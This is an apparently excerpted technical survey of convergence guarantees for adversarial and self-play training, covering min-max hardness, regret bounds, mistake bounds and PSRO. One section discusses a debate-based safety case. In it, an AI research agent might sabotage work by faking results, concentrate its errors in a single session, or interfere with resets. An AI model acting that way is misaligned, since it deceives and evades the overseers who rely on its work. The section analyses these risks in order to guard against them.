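A company that trains both attacker and defender can record both sides' moves, so the slow rate needn't apply to it. The number of possible moves is a bigger obstacle. When each player has d moves, Zhang's algorithm has a gap of about √(d/T) after T rounds, and no algorithm can do much better. With a million possible attacks, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes something like 100 million rounds, before constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is useless for a language model, where every possible prompt is a move. Zhang's algorithm also plays a running average of strategies it learns internally, so it needs the same averaging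 that is hard to do with networks.

### Neural networks and stationary points

A neural network's loss is generally neither bowl-shaped nor dome-shaped in its parameters, so theorists look for something much weaker than an equilibrium, called a stationary point. This is a pair of strategies at which neither player's gradient gives a direction in which to improve. If each parameter has a permitted range, a gradient may still push against the edge of that range. An approximate stationary point also allows small gradients in permitted directions, up to a tolerance ε.

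This is a weak requirement, as an example from Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, shows. The defender picks a number x, the attacker picks a number u between −5 and 5, and the loss is

> ½(x − u)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1)

At x = u = 0 the loss is 0 and both gradients are zero, so the pair is stationary. But the attacker could raise the loss to 12.5 by choosing 5 or −5. Either player would also gain from a small move in either direction, because the loss is at a local minimum in the attacker's variable and a local maximum in the defender's. The gradients don't show this because they measure only the slope at the point itself.

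Even stationary points are hard to find. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding them is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, but the proof that it exists gives no fast way to find it. In the standard example, a searcher must find a dead end in a building where each room has at most one door in and one door out. The searcher starts in a room with a door out but no door in. Following the doors must eventually lead to a dead end, because the building is finite and the path can never return to a room it has already visited. But the path could pass through an astronomical number of rooms, and the searcher can look up only one room's neighbours at a time. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including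 this one. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Finding a stationary point is far easier when a single network is trained alone. Each gradient step lowers the loss, and the loss can't fall forever, so gradient descent reaches tolerance ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². In a game, the attacker's step may undo the defender's progress. Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove that no general substitute for the falling loss is available unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. They connect this result to the tendency of min-max algorithms to cycle.

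Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved a similar result in 2021, but only for games in which one player's choice restricts the other's. Their result didn't cover ordinary adversarial training, where the attack set doesn't depend on the defender's parameters. The February proof covers independent constraints, with each parameter free to take any value between 0 and 1.

Despite PPAD-hardness, a fast method that nobody has found could still exist. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound that rules out any such method that learns about the game only by evaluating the loss and its gradient, as standard neural-network training does. The bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between evaluations.

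These proofs use complicated losses built from logical circuits, but the problem is also hard for simple losses. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) showed that it is PPAD-hard even when the loss is a sum of products of at most two different variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proved hardness for quadratic losses by studying contests between two teams. The game is easy if every product pairs a defender's parameter with an attacker's, as in xy. The difficulty arises when both players also have products of two of their own parameters. Neural networks contain many such products because they multiply the weights of one layer by the weights of the next.

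The difficulty is milder with very few parameters. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which each player chooses a single number. It proves a weaker form of hardness, which rules out methods that reach very high accuracy with little computation, again under a standard assumption. Its lower bound on the number of evaluations grows only as 1/√ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy raises the bound about tenfold. The exponential growth in evaluations appears only as the number of parameters increases.

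### Are practical games as hard as the worst case?

A hardness proof shows that fast algorithms fail on some games. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's games encode a hard computational problem, so that finding any stationary point also solves that problem. The proof gives no reason to think that a real GAN or red-teaming loop encodes such a problem. Ordinary deep learning is an encouraging precedent. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary smooth loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely trains useful networks.

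Some theory supports this optimism. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games in which the loss is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. They prove that if both networks have two layers, are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. This equilibrium is global for the training game, which is a much stronger result than a stationary point. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

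The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each player's own part of the loss must be strongly curved in its outputs, which pulls play towards a resting point as friction does in the Dirac-GAN. The required width of the hidden layer also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the size of each input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 40 billion units, ignoring the other factors in the bound. Real networks may well converge at far smaller widths, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

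Dong and colleagues make no assumption about width. They define a measure of how far the attacker is from a point where its gradient is zero, and add a large multiple of it to the loss. Minimising this sum is an ordinary minimisation problem, so the method can't cycle. It finds an approximate stationary point in about 1/ε² steps, the same rate as for a single network.

Their theorem depends on a regularity condition, which holds if the loss curves up or down in every direction wherever the attacker's gradient is zero. Large networks tend to have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so an attacker that is a network would probably fail this test. An attacker that makes small changes to an image is more likely to pass. Even then, the result may be of little use to the defender. The example with a loss of 0 and a worst case of 12.5 satisfies all of Dong and colleagues' conditions,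 and their method could stop there.

The worst-case results therefore rule out a general guarantee that a better optimiser will make the loop converge, but they don't show that any particular loop will fail. Ordinary deep learning is also a weaker precedent than it looks. When engineers train a single network, falling short of the best solution does little harm, because the loss they reach is a fair guide to how good the network is. In a game, the loss measures only how the defender does against the current attacker, so it can be low because the defender is strong or because the attacker has got stuck.

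### Guarantees that begin "if training converges"

In a small convex-concave game, an engineer can use extragradient and calculate in advance how many steps will bring the gap below a target. Engineers usually can't calculate this for neural networks, so they have to check each run for convergence afterward.

A flat training curve is poor evidence of convergence, because engineers commonly reduce the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which stops any loop, even one that was circling. A better test is to compute both players' gradients at the final checkpoint, averaged over plenty of data. If either is large, the pair isn't stationary and the guarantee doesn't apply. If both are small, the pair is approximately stationary, but Dong and colleagues' example would pass this test perfectly.

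A theorem about equilibrium, such as the one Liu and colleagues prove for language-model self-play, applies only if no attack in the whole attack set does appreciably better than the current one. Proving this requires an upper bound on the loss that the best attack could cause. Such a bound for the final defender is already a worst-case guarantee, whether or not the loop converged.

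## What can be proved about a loop that never settles?

The equilibrium argument bounds a defender's loss against every attack in the attack set, but only if the loop converges. Weaker results hold for any loop. They concern a single frozen checkpoint, the whole history of checkpoints, or the total number of times a defender can fail if it keeps learning.

### One frozen checkpoint

Take any checkpoint d and run the best available attack search against it. Call the attack it finds â. Let δ be the amount by which the search fell short: the highest loss that any attack in the attack set could cause, minus L(d, â). Then for every attack a in the set,

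> L(d, a) ≤ L(d, â) + δ

This follows from the definition of δ, no matter how the engineers trained d. If the search finds an attack with a loss of 0.2 and δ is 0.05, no attack in the set causes a loss above 0.25, including attacks that nobody has thought of.

An ordinary search doesn't determine δ, because it produces one attack, whose loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In Dong and colleagues' example, with the defender at x = 0, a gradient search that starts at u = 0 stays there and finds a loss of 0. The true maximum is 12.5, so δ is 12.5.

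Engineers can bound δ in some cases. If they can try every attack in the set, δ is 0. If the loss is dome-shaped in the attack's parameters, δ is at most the slope where the search stopped times the distance to the farthest attack, so a slope of 0.001 and a distance of 10 give a δ of at most 0.01. If the loss can't change faster than a known rate, testing a grid of attacks also gives a bound, as long as every untested attack is close to a tested one. Such grids soon become too large to test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and trying just two values for each would take about 10^925 tests. For a neural network, a useful bound on δ usually has to come from a certificate, which is a proof about that particular model.

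### What the history guarantees

The record of a training run supports a different bound, which depends on regret. Suppose the loop runs for T rounds, with defenders d₁ to d_T and attacks a₁ to a_T. The attacker's regret, R_A, is the total loss that the best single attack would have caused against all T defenders, minus the total loss that the attacker actually caused. By this definition, no attack a could have caused a total above the actual total plus R_A. Dividing by T gives

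> average of L(d_t, a) ≤ average of L(d_t, a_t) + R_A/T

The left side is the expected loss of a mixture that picks each of the T defender checkpoints with equal probability. The bound covers every attack in the attack set, whether or not the attacker ever played it. It has the same form as the bound for a frozen checkpoint, with R_A/T in place of δ. This helps because some learning rules provably keep regret small whatever the opponent does, so nobody has to search for the best attack to know that R_A is low.

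Freund and Schapire (1996) proved such a bound for multiplicative weights in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. For an attacker with m possible attacks and losses between 0 and 1, the average regret R_A/T is at most √(2 ln m / T) + ln m / T. With a million attacks and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.054. The bound depends on m only through its logarithm, so a trillion attacks would raise it only to 0.077. However, the rule requires the loss that every attack would have had in every round, which for a million attacks means 10 billion evaluations.

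The bound explains why the mixture of checkpoints in rock-paper-scissors can't be exploited, even though the latest checkpoint can always be exploited. In the version below, the attacker sees each new defender and plays the best response to it. The defender then switches to the move that would have beaten that attack.

| Round | Defender | Attacker | Actual loss | Loss to rock | Loss to paper | Loss to scissors |
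|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth round repeats the first, so the average observed loss stays at 1. Over the three rounds, repeating any single attack would have caused a total loss of 0 instead of 3, so the attacker's regret is −3, or −1 per round. The bound is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which is the value of the game, and no attack can cause an average loss above 0 against the uniform mixture of the three defenders. If the run stops partway through a cycle, the mixture is slightly uneven. After 100 rounds, for example, one move has a share of 34 per cent and the other two have 33 per cent each, so the exploitability is 0.01.

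The bound covers only the attack set, and the Dirac-GAN shows that a mixture of generators can satisfy it and still differ from the real data. In the linear version, the generator's output θ averages 0 over a lap, so the loss ψθ also averages 0 for every fixed slope ψ. This means no linear discriminator can exploit a mixture of all the generators from one lap. But the real data are all at 0, while the mixture's outputs range from −1 to 1, so a nonlinear discriminator could easily tell them apart.

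### Adding the defender's regret

The history bound is of little use if the observed loss is high and the attacker's regret is not correspondingly negative. The defender's own regret, R_D, limits the observed loss. It is the defender's actual total loss, minus the total that the best single defender would have had against the same attacks. Against any fixed mixture of attacks, some single defender has an average loss of at most v, the value of the game. The average observed loss is therefore at most v + R_D/T. Substituting this into the history bound gives

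> average of L(d_t, a) ≤ v + (R_A + R_D)/T

The exploitability of the mixture of past defenses is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. The same bound holds for the mixture of past attacks, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, so the two mixtures form an approximate equilibrium. Freund and Schapire derived this for a defender that uses multiplicative weights against an attacker that best-responds in every round, and used it to give a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem.

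In the two-move game from the first section, where averaging failed, the four losses in the cycle are 1, −2, 4 and −2, which average 0.25. An attacker who always played B would have averaged 1, so the attacker's regret is 0.75 per round. A defender who always played A would have lost 1 in half the rounds and gained 2 in the others, an average loss of −0.5, so the defender's regret is also 0.75. The mixture's exploitability is 1, which is within the 1.5 sum of the two regrets. Longer training doesn't help, because neither player's average regret shrinks.

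Players who use multiplicative weights also circle, but their average regret shrinks. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from regret alone whether a system converges or cycles forever. In their continuous-time model, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t. In rock-paper-scissors, if the attacker starts at one-third each and the defender at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the players' total regrets never sum to more than ln 12, about 2.5. After 250 units of time, the exploitability of the defender's average strategy is therefore at most 0.01, while its current strategy is still circling as widely as it did at the start.

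The averages can approach equilibrium much faster with a better update rule. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) studies a version of multiplicative weights that counts the latest result twice. If both players use it, with losses between −1 and 1, their combined regret is at most 2(ln m + ln n) + 1 however long they play, where m and n are their numbers of moves. With 1,000 moves each, about 2,900 rounds guarantee an exploitability of 0.01, compared with about 2.2 million under the standard bound for ordinary multiplicative weights.

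### The price of a mixture

To use the history bound, engineers have to keep the checkpoints and draw from them. Chen, Lucier and colleagues did this in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) with neural networks that recognise handwritten characters. Each round, an attacker weighted a fixed list of image corruptions, giving more weight to those that had caused the most loss so far, and they trained a new network on the weighted blend. The output was a uniform mixture of all the networks.

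Their theorem allows for imperfect training. If each network's loss on its blend is within 10 per cent of the best achievable, the mixture's expected loss on the worst corruption is at most 1.1 times the lowest worst-case loss any single network could have, plus a regret term of √(2 ln m / T) for m corruptions. Chen and colleagues also prove that finding a single solution this good is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known and most researchers think none exists. The problem remains hard even if training on any given blend always works perfectly.

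Averaging the networks' weights doesn't solve this problem, because the history bound doesn't cover the averaged network. For example, a tiny network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x outputs x when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1. Averaging those weights gives 0 for each, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Averaging the networks' predictions does preserve the guarantee if the loss is convex in the prediction, and Chen and colleagues note that most standard training losses are. But then every saved network has to run on every input, and some outputs, such as moves in a game or written replies, have no sensible average.

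The draw also has to stay secret, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) makes this condition explicit for image classifiers by defining a mixture in which the draw is independent of the input, so that no adversary can influence it. If the attacker sees the draw, the relevant measure is what Hait and colleagues call random-iterate convergence, which concerns the exploitability of a typical single strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, that exploitability stays at 1.

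Even a secret draw offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If a new checkpoint is drawn for each attempt, an attack that works on only one checkpoint in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a mixture of classifiers is never less robust than its worst member. Mixing equally robust checkpoints therefore can't reduce robustness, but adding weak checkpoints to a strong one can.

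A more basic difficulty with neural attackers is that training them by gradient descent generally gives no regret bound. Multiplicative weights has one because it tracks every attack on a finite list. Measuring a neural attacker's regret means finding the single attack that would have done best against the whole history, which is another search with an unknown δ.

### Counting failures

A defender that keeps learning after deployment can have a limit on its total number of errors. Suppose a company has 1,048,576 (2^20) candidate filters for malicious requests. One of them is never wrong, but the company doesn't know which. The halving algorithm judges each request by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Whenever the vote is wrong, it discards every candidate that voted with the majority, which is at least half of those remaining. The perfect candidate is never discarded, so the algorithm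 makes at most 20 errors. With N candidates, it makes at most log₂ N errors.

This mistake bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and designs every request to fool it. But it doesn't limit when the last error can happen. If the bound is 20, an attacker could cause 19 errors in the first week and the twentieth ten years later, so a long quiet period doesn't prove that the errors have stopped. The number of errors so far does limit how many are left, so after 15 errors, at most five more can occur.

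The algorithm also has to learn the right answer after each error, and one candidate has to be perfect. If none is, a weighted random vote does nearly as well as the best candidate. Freund and Schapire's regret bound limits the vote's expected errors over 10,000 requests to about 540 more than that candidate's.

The halving bound is too large to be useful for large neural networks. A network stored in b bits has at most 2^b possible settings, so the bound is b errors, which is 16 billion for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. The algorithm is also infeasible to run at that size, because it has to count the votes of all the remaining settings.

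With infinitely many candidates, there may be no finite bound on the number of errors. Suppose each request has a risk score between 0 and 1, and each candidate filter blocks everything above some cut-off. The attacker first sends a request with a score of 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the request is harmless and the true cut-off is higher. If the filter lets it through, the request is harmful and the true cut-off is lower. The filter is wrong either way, and half the range of cut-offs is still possible. The attacker then sends a request with a score in the middle of that half, and keeps repeating this. After any number of errors, some cut-off still agrees with all the correct answers so far.

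If the filter's learning algorithm is deterministic, the attacker can work out the whole exchange in advance and fix a true cut-off that produces it, so it doesn't have to choose the cut-off as it goes along. With n evenly spaced cut-offs instead of a continuous range, this strategy forces about log₂ n errors, so the halving algorithm is essentially the best possible. On a computer that stores the cut-off as a 32-bit number, the bound is 32 errors.

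The same problem is easy when the requests are random. Suppose the filter has seen 1,000 requests with their correct labels and places its cut-off anywhere between the highest harmless score and the lowest harmful one. On average, it will misjudge at most about two in every 1,000 further requests from the same source. A low error rate on random requests is therefore a poor guide to how many failures an attacker can cause.

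### Training until the attack search fails

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses mistake bounds to design an attacker-defender loop that provably ends. The loop doesn't require a description of the attack set, only access to a perfect attack oracle, meaning an attack search with δ = 0. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns a successful attack or correctly reports that none exists.

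The CycleRobust algorithm queries the oracle about each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, a learner with a mistake bound, such as the halving algorithm, updates the classifier. Training ends after a full pass without a successful attack.

Every successful attack is an error by the learner. If one of the 1,048,576 candidates resists every attack, at most 20 attacks can succeed, so the loop makes at most 21 passes. For 10,000 training examples, that is at most 210,000 queries. The final classifier resists every attack in the set on every training example. Montasser and colleagues prove that it also has a low failure rate on new examples if the training set is large enough. The number of examples needed grows with the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of errors an attacker can force the best deterministic learner to make.

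The learner's mistake bound is essential. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) shows that without one, if the learner is only guaranteed to work on random samples, the number of oracle queries may have to grow in proportion to the number of possible attacks.

Perfect oracles are generally unattainable, even for simple attack sets. Montasser and colleagues give two weaker guarantees for imperfect attackers. The first applies to a classifier that keeps learning after deployment. Each successful attack still counts as one error, so the limit of 20 holds for any attacker, provided that some candidate resists that attacker and the classifier learns the true label after each successful attack.

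The second guarantee applies to a classifier that engineers freeze before release. They attack the classifier on random examples, update it whenever an attack succeeds, and release the first version that survives a long enough run of attacks. If there are at most 21 versions, surviving about 600 attacks in a row gives 95 per cent confidence that the attacker's success rate against the released version is below 1 per cent. Training takes fewer than 13,000 attacks. But the guarantee covers only the same attacker using the same method, and a stronger one might succeed far more often.

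In 2021, Montasser and colleagues wrote that nobody had a formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training would produce classifiers able to resist new attacks, even from the algorithm used in training.

### A setting that never stops moving

Adaptive conformal inference, a forecasting method, has a long-run guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for forecasts that give a range instead of a single number. Suppose the range should miss the true value 10 per cent of the time. The method has a single adjustable setting, α_t, and a lower setting gives a wider range. After each forecast,

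> α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(0.1 − err_t)

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With γ = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which is exactly the intended ratio.

The proof relies on the setting always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If the setting falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next forecast must be a hit and the setting rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must be a miss and the setting falls. The setting's total movement after T rounds is γ times the difference between the intended and actual numbers of misses, so that difference can't grow without limit. If the setting starts at 0.1, the miss rate after T rounds is within 181/T of 10 per cent, which is within 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and within 0.2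 percentage points after 100,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Its miss rate over two-year windows stayed close to 10 per cent. A version with a fixed setting failed badly on several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The long-run rate guarantees little about any particular forecast. A useless method could meet the target by giving an infinitely wide range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. An adversary who controls the outcomes can also cause many misses in a row. Starting from a setting of 0.1, there can be 23 before the range becomes infinitely wide. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they depend on how much the data shift.

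The guarantee also keeps the setting from settling, even on steady data. Over a million rounds, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's miss count would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference has to stay within 181, so it must keep making its ranges slightly too wide or too narrow to correct the count. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that every method with so tight a limit has this problem. If the permitted difference grows at least as fast as √T, the problem disappears, apart from constant factors. The paper's method uses ordinary conformal forecasts and overrides them only when the count is about to break the limit.

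### Where single failures are tolerable

These averages and totals allow some failures and don't limit how bad each one is. They are useful where one failure does little damage and people can correct the system before many more occur. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to build a safety case on this basis, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an advanced AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

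The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, simulating a human, decides who wins. The rules should make honesty the best strategy. The argument then makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
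4. An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires training to converge, which real loops often fail to do. As evidence of convergence, Buhl and colleagues propose in the sketch to check that further training brings diminishing returns, but a loop that circles or gets stuck could also show this. For stronger evidence, they suggest, among other things, freezing one debater and training the other against it. It is encouraging if the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, but the opponent, like any fresh attacker, may have missed the best strategy. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show that the debaters have explored all the highly rewarded strategies.

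The other claims rely on averages. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most of order ρk√T. If k is 100, and ignoring constants, this averages ρ/10 per decision over a million decisions and ρ/100 over 100 million. The errors that remain even at equilibrium add up to ε′ρ per decision, which doesn't shrink with time.

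The bound is reassuring only if ρ is small, so Buhl and colleagues place the agent in an offline datacentre and let it work for perhaps 12 hours. They then have a separate version of the model check the agent's research paper in repeated debates before they reset the datacentre. They argue that successful sabotage would take many bad actions within one session. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent and sabotage takes ten errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million.

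A scheming agent's errors might not be independent. Over 1,000 sessions, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could save them all for one session without raising the average. The sketch relies on frequent retraining and resets to prevent this, but warns that an agent might interfere with the resets or coordinate across sessions in some other way.

The fourth claim is about the deployment at least as much as the model, and it requires a careful account of everything that could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases on this point because they tend to be justifications written after development, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

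Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails in high-stakes uses, where a few errors could be disastrous. Retraining after an error can't undo a disaster it has already caused. They suggest running debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This could keep the error rate down, but the remaining errors could still do harm.

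## Does training against a population stop game-playing agents from going in circles?

Developers of game-playing agents often train each new agent against a collection of earlier ones, so that it doesn't forget how to beat the older agents while learning to beat the latest. In theory this prevents cycling, but the guarantee usually applies to a mixture of agents, and reaching that mixture may take more rounds of training than anyone can run. In practice, the method has produced agents that beat nearly every human they played, though a few opponents beat them repeatedly.

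### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues show how self-play goes wrong in a game where each agent is just a point in a disc. When agent v = (v₁, v₂) plays agent w = (w₁, w₂), v's score is

> v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

and a positive score is a win. On the rim of a disc of radius 1, the score is the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. Each agent therefore beats everyone up to half a turn anticlockwise of it and loses to everyone up to half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly round the rim play rock-paper-scissors.

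Suppose self-play starts on the rim and each new copy is 40 degrees clockwise of the last. Every copy beats its predecessor by 0.64. The first four copies also beat the original agent, but the fifth is 200 degrees away from it and loses to it by 0.34. The ninth copy is identical to the original, so the nine updates made no overall progress.

An agent's exploitability in this game is its distance from the centre, so every copy on the rim has exploitability 1. The agent at the centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium. Gradient steps don't lead there, because the direction that most improves an agent's score against its own copy is at right angles to the line from the centre. Very small steps move the agent in a circle, and larger ones make it spiral outward, as in the Dirac-GAN.

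A mixture of three evenly spaced agents on the rim also ties with every opponent on average, so a population can contain an equilibrium even if each member is as exploitable as possible. But a new agent learns nothing by training against that mixture, because the gradients from the three opponents cancel exactly. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles* that gradients from different opponents can cancel in nontransitive games.

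The term "population-based training" can also refer to a different method, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017 to tune the learning process. Engineers train many copies of a model with different hyperparameters, such as learning rates, and periodically replace the worst copies with altered versions of the best. The copies need not play each other, and in the disc game they could all circle the rim at different speeds. Engineers have to change each agent's opponents to stop the circling.

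### Fictitious play

The oldest way to train against a population is fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average past play. George Brown proposed it in 1951. With neural networks, engineers approximate it by training each new agent against opponents drawn at random from all earlier checkpoints.

Julia Robinson's 1951 convergence guarantee for fictitious play covers only the players' average strategies, and their latest strategies may keep cycling. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a run of rock-paper-scissors in which the players cycle through the three moves forever but stay on each move for longer and longer. On lap 10 they stay on the three moves for 35, 36 and 37 rounds, and on lap 100 for 305, 306 and 307. The guarantee therefore still requires playing a mixture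 of checkpoints.

The average may also improve very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap from equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014, but only by letting an adversary break ties between equally good moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten moves per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues extend this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2. Their game for k = 8 has 76 moves per player, and cutting the gap tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. These games are carefully constructed, and Karlin's rate holds for some simpler families, but no single rate of the form t^(−1/k) holds for all games.

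### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past move equal weight, including early blunders. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game. Each player starts with a population of one or more strategies, and then:

1. The algorithm fills in a table of results for every pairing of the two populations.
2. It finds the equilibrium of the game in which players may use only those strategies.
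3. For each player, it finds the best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. It adds any new best responses to the populations and repeats, stopping when there are none.

If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, the first round adds paper. In the game limited to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the second round adds scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response beats that, so the algorithm stops.

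When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, including those outside the populations. The final mixtures are therefore an equilibrium, and their full guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has played. In a finite game the algorithm must eventually stop, because every round adds at least one new strategy.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapt the method to games too large for exact calculation. PSRO uses deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, to find an approximate best response, and fills in the table by playing repeated matches. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) note in *NeuPL* that there is no efficient way to tell a true best response from a good one that has temporarily stopped improving. Developers often cut each training run short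 on a schedule set by hand. The shortfall δ from the previous section is therefore unknown here too.

### Stopping early

In large games, developers nearly always stop PSRO before it finishes. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that this can leave a player more exploitable than at the start. In their example, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and strategies 1 and 3 tie. Both players start with strategy 1, which has exploitability 1. Double oracle adds strategy 2, which beats strategy 1, so the equilibrium of the game with only these two strategies is to always play strategy 2. Exploitability rises to 2, because an opponent can play strategy 3, which isn't yet in the table. (McAleer and colleagues add both players' figures, giving 2 and then 4.) According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), exploitability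 may increase arbitrarily before PSRO converges.

McAleer and colleagues' remedy, anytime double oracle, changes the second step. Each player chooses the mixture of its own population that does best against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. In the example, that mixture is strategy 1 two-thirds of the time and strategy 2 one-third. An opponent can then gain at most 2/3 on average, which is lower than either earlier figure. Exploitability never rises from one round to the next, because the old mixture is still available after the population grows.

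Finding that mixture exactly is impractical in large games. The deep-learning version, anytime PSRO, trains an opponent against the mixture while adjusting the mixture against that opponent. It lacks the exact method's guarantee, but exploitability tended not to rise in McAleer and colleagues' experiments. Even the exact method guarantees only that stopping later is no worse than stopping earlier, not that the final mixture will reach any particular level of exploitability.

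### How many rounds might it take?

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give a game in which double oracle is very slow. Two players each pick a number, and the player with the bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number allowed. If the highest number in the populations so far is 57, the best response is never above 58, because 58 gets the bonus against 57 and larger numbers don't. The highest number therefore rises by at most one each round. If the players enter their numbers as 30 binary digits, the rules remain short, but there are over a billion numbers to choose from. From a random start, double oracle needs hundreds of millions of rounds on average.

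Choosing the mixture differently doesn't remove the problem. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that uses only the results of matches within the population, and for any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The paper's alternative trains several candidate agents, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each one added, and adds the one with the lowest estimate. In several test games, this method reached lower exploitability in fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO, though it too relies on finding strong opponents outside the population.

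Zhang and Sandholm observe that double oracle usually converges fast in practice, and that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play even in very large games. But strong play is weaker evidence than low exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that a finite population is never enough to rule out a cycle it only partly covers. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was simply the worse move.

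### Spinning tops

Modest populations work well in games that people actually play, and Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the reason is the shape of those games. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre.

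Cycles among strategies of intermediate strength can be extremely long. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by imagining players who use their early moves to signal their strategy, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way before either loses the chance to win, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that no population could cover every cycle in the game.

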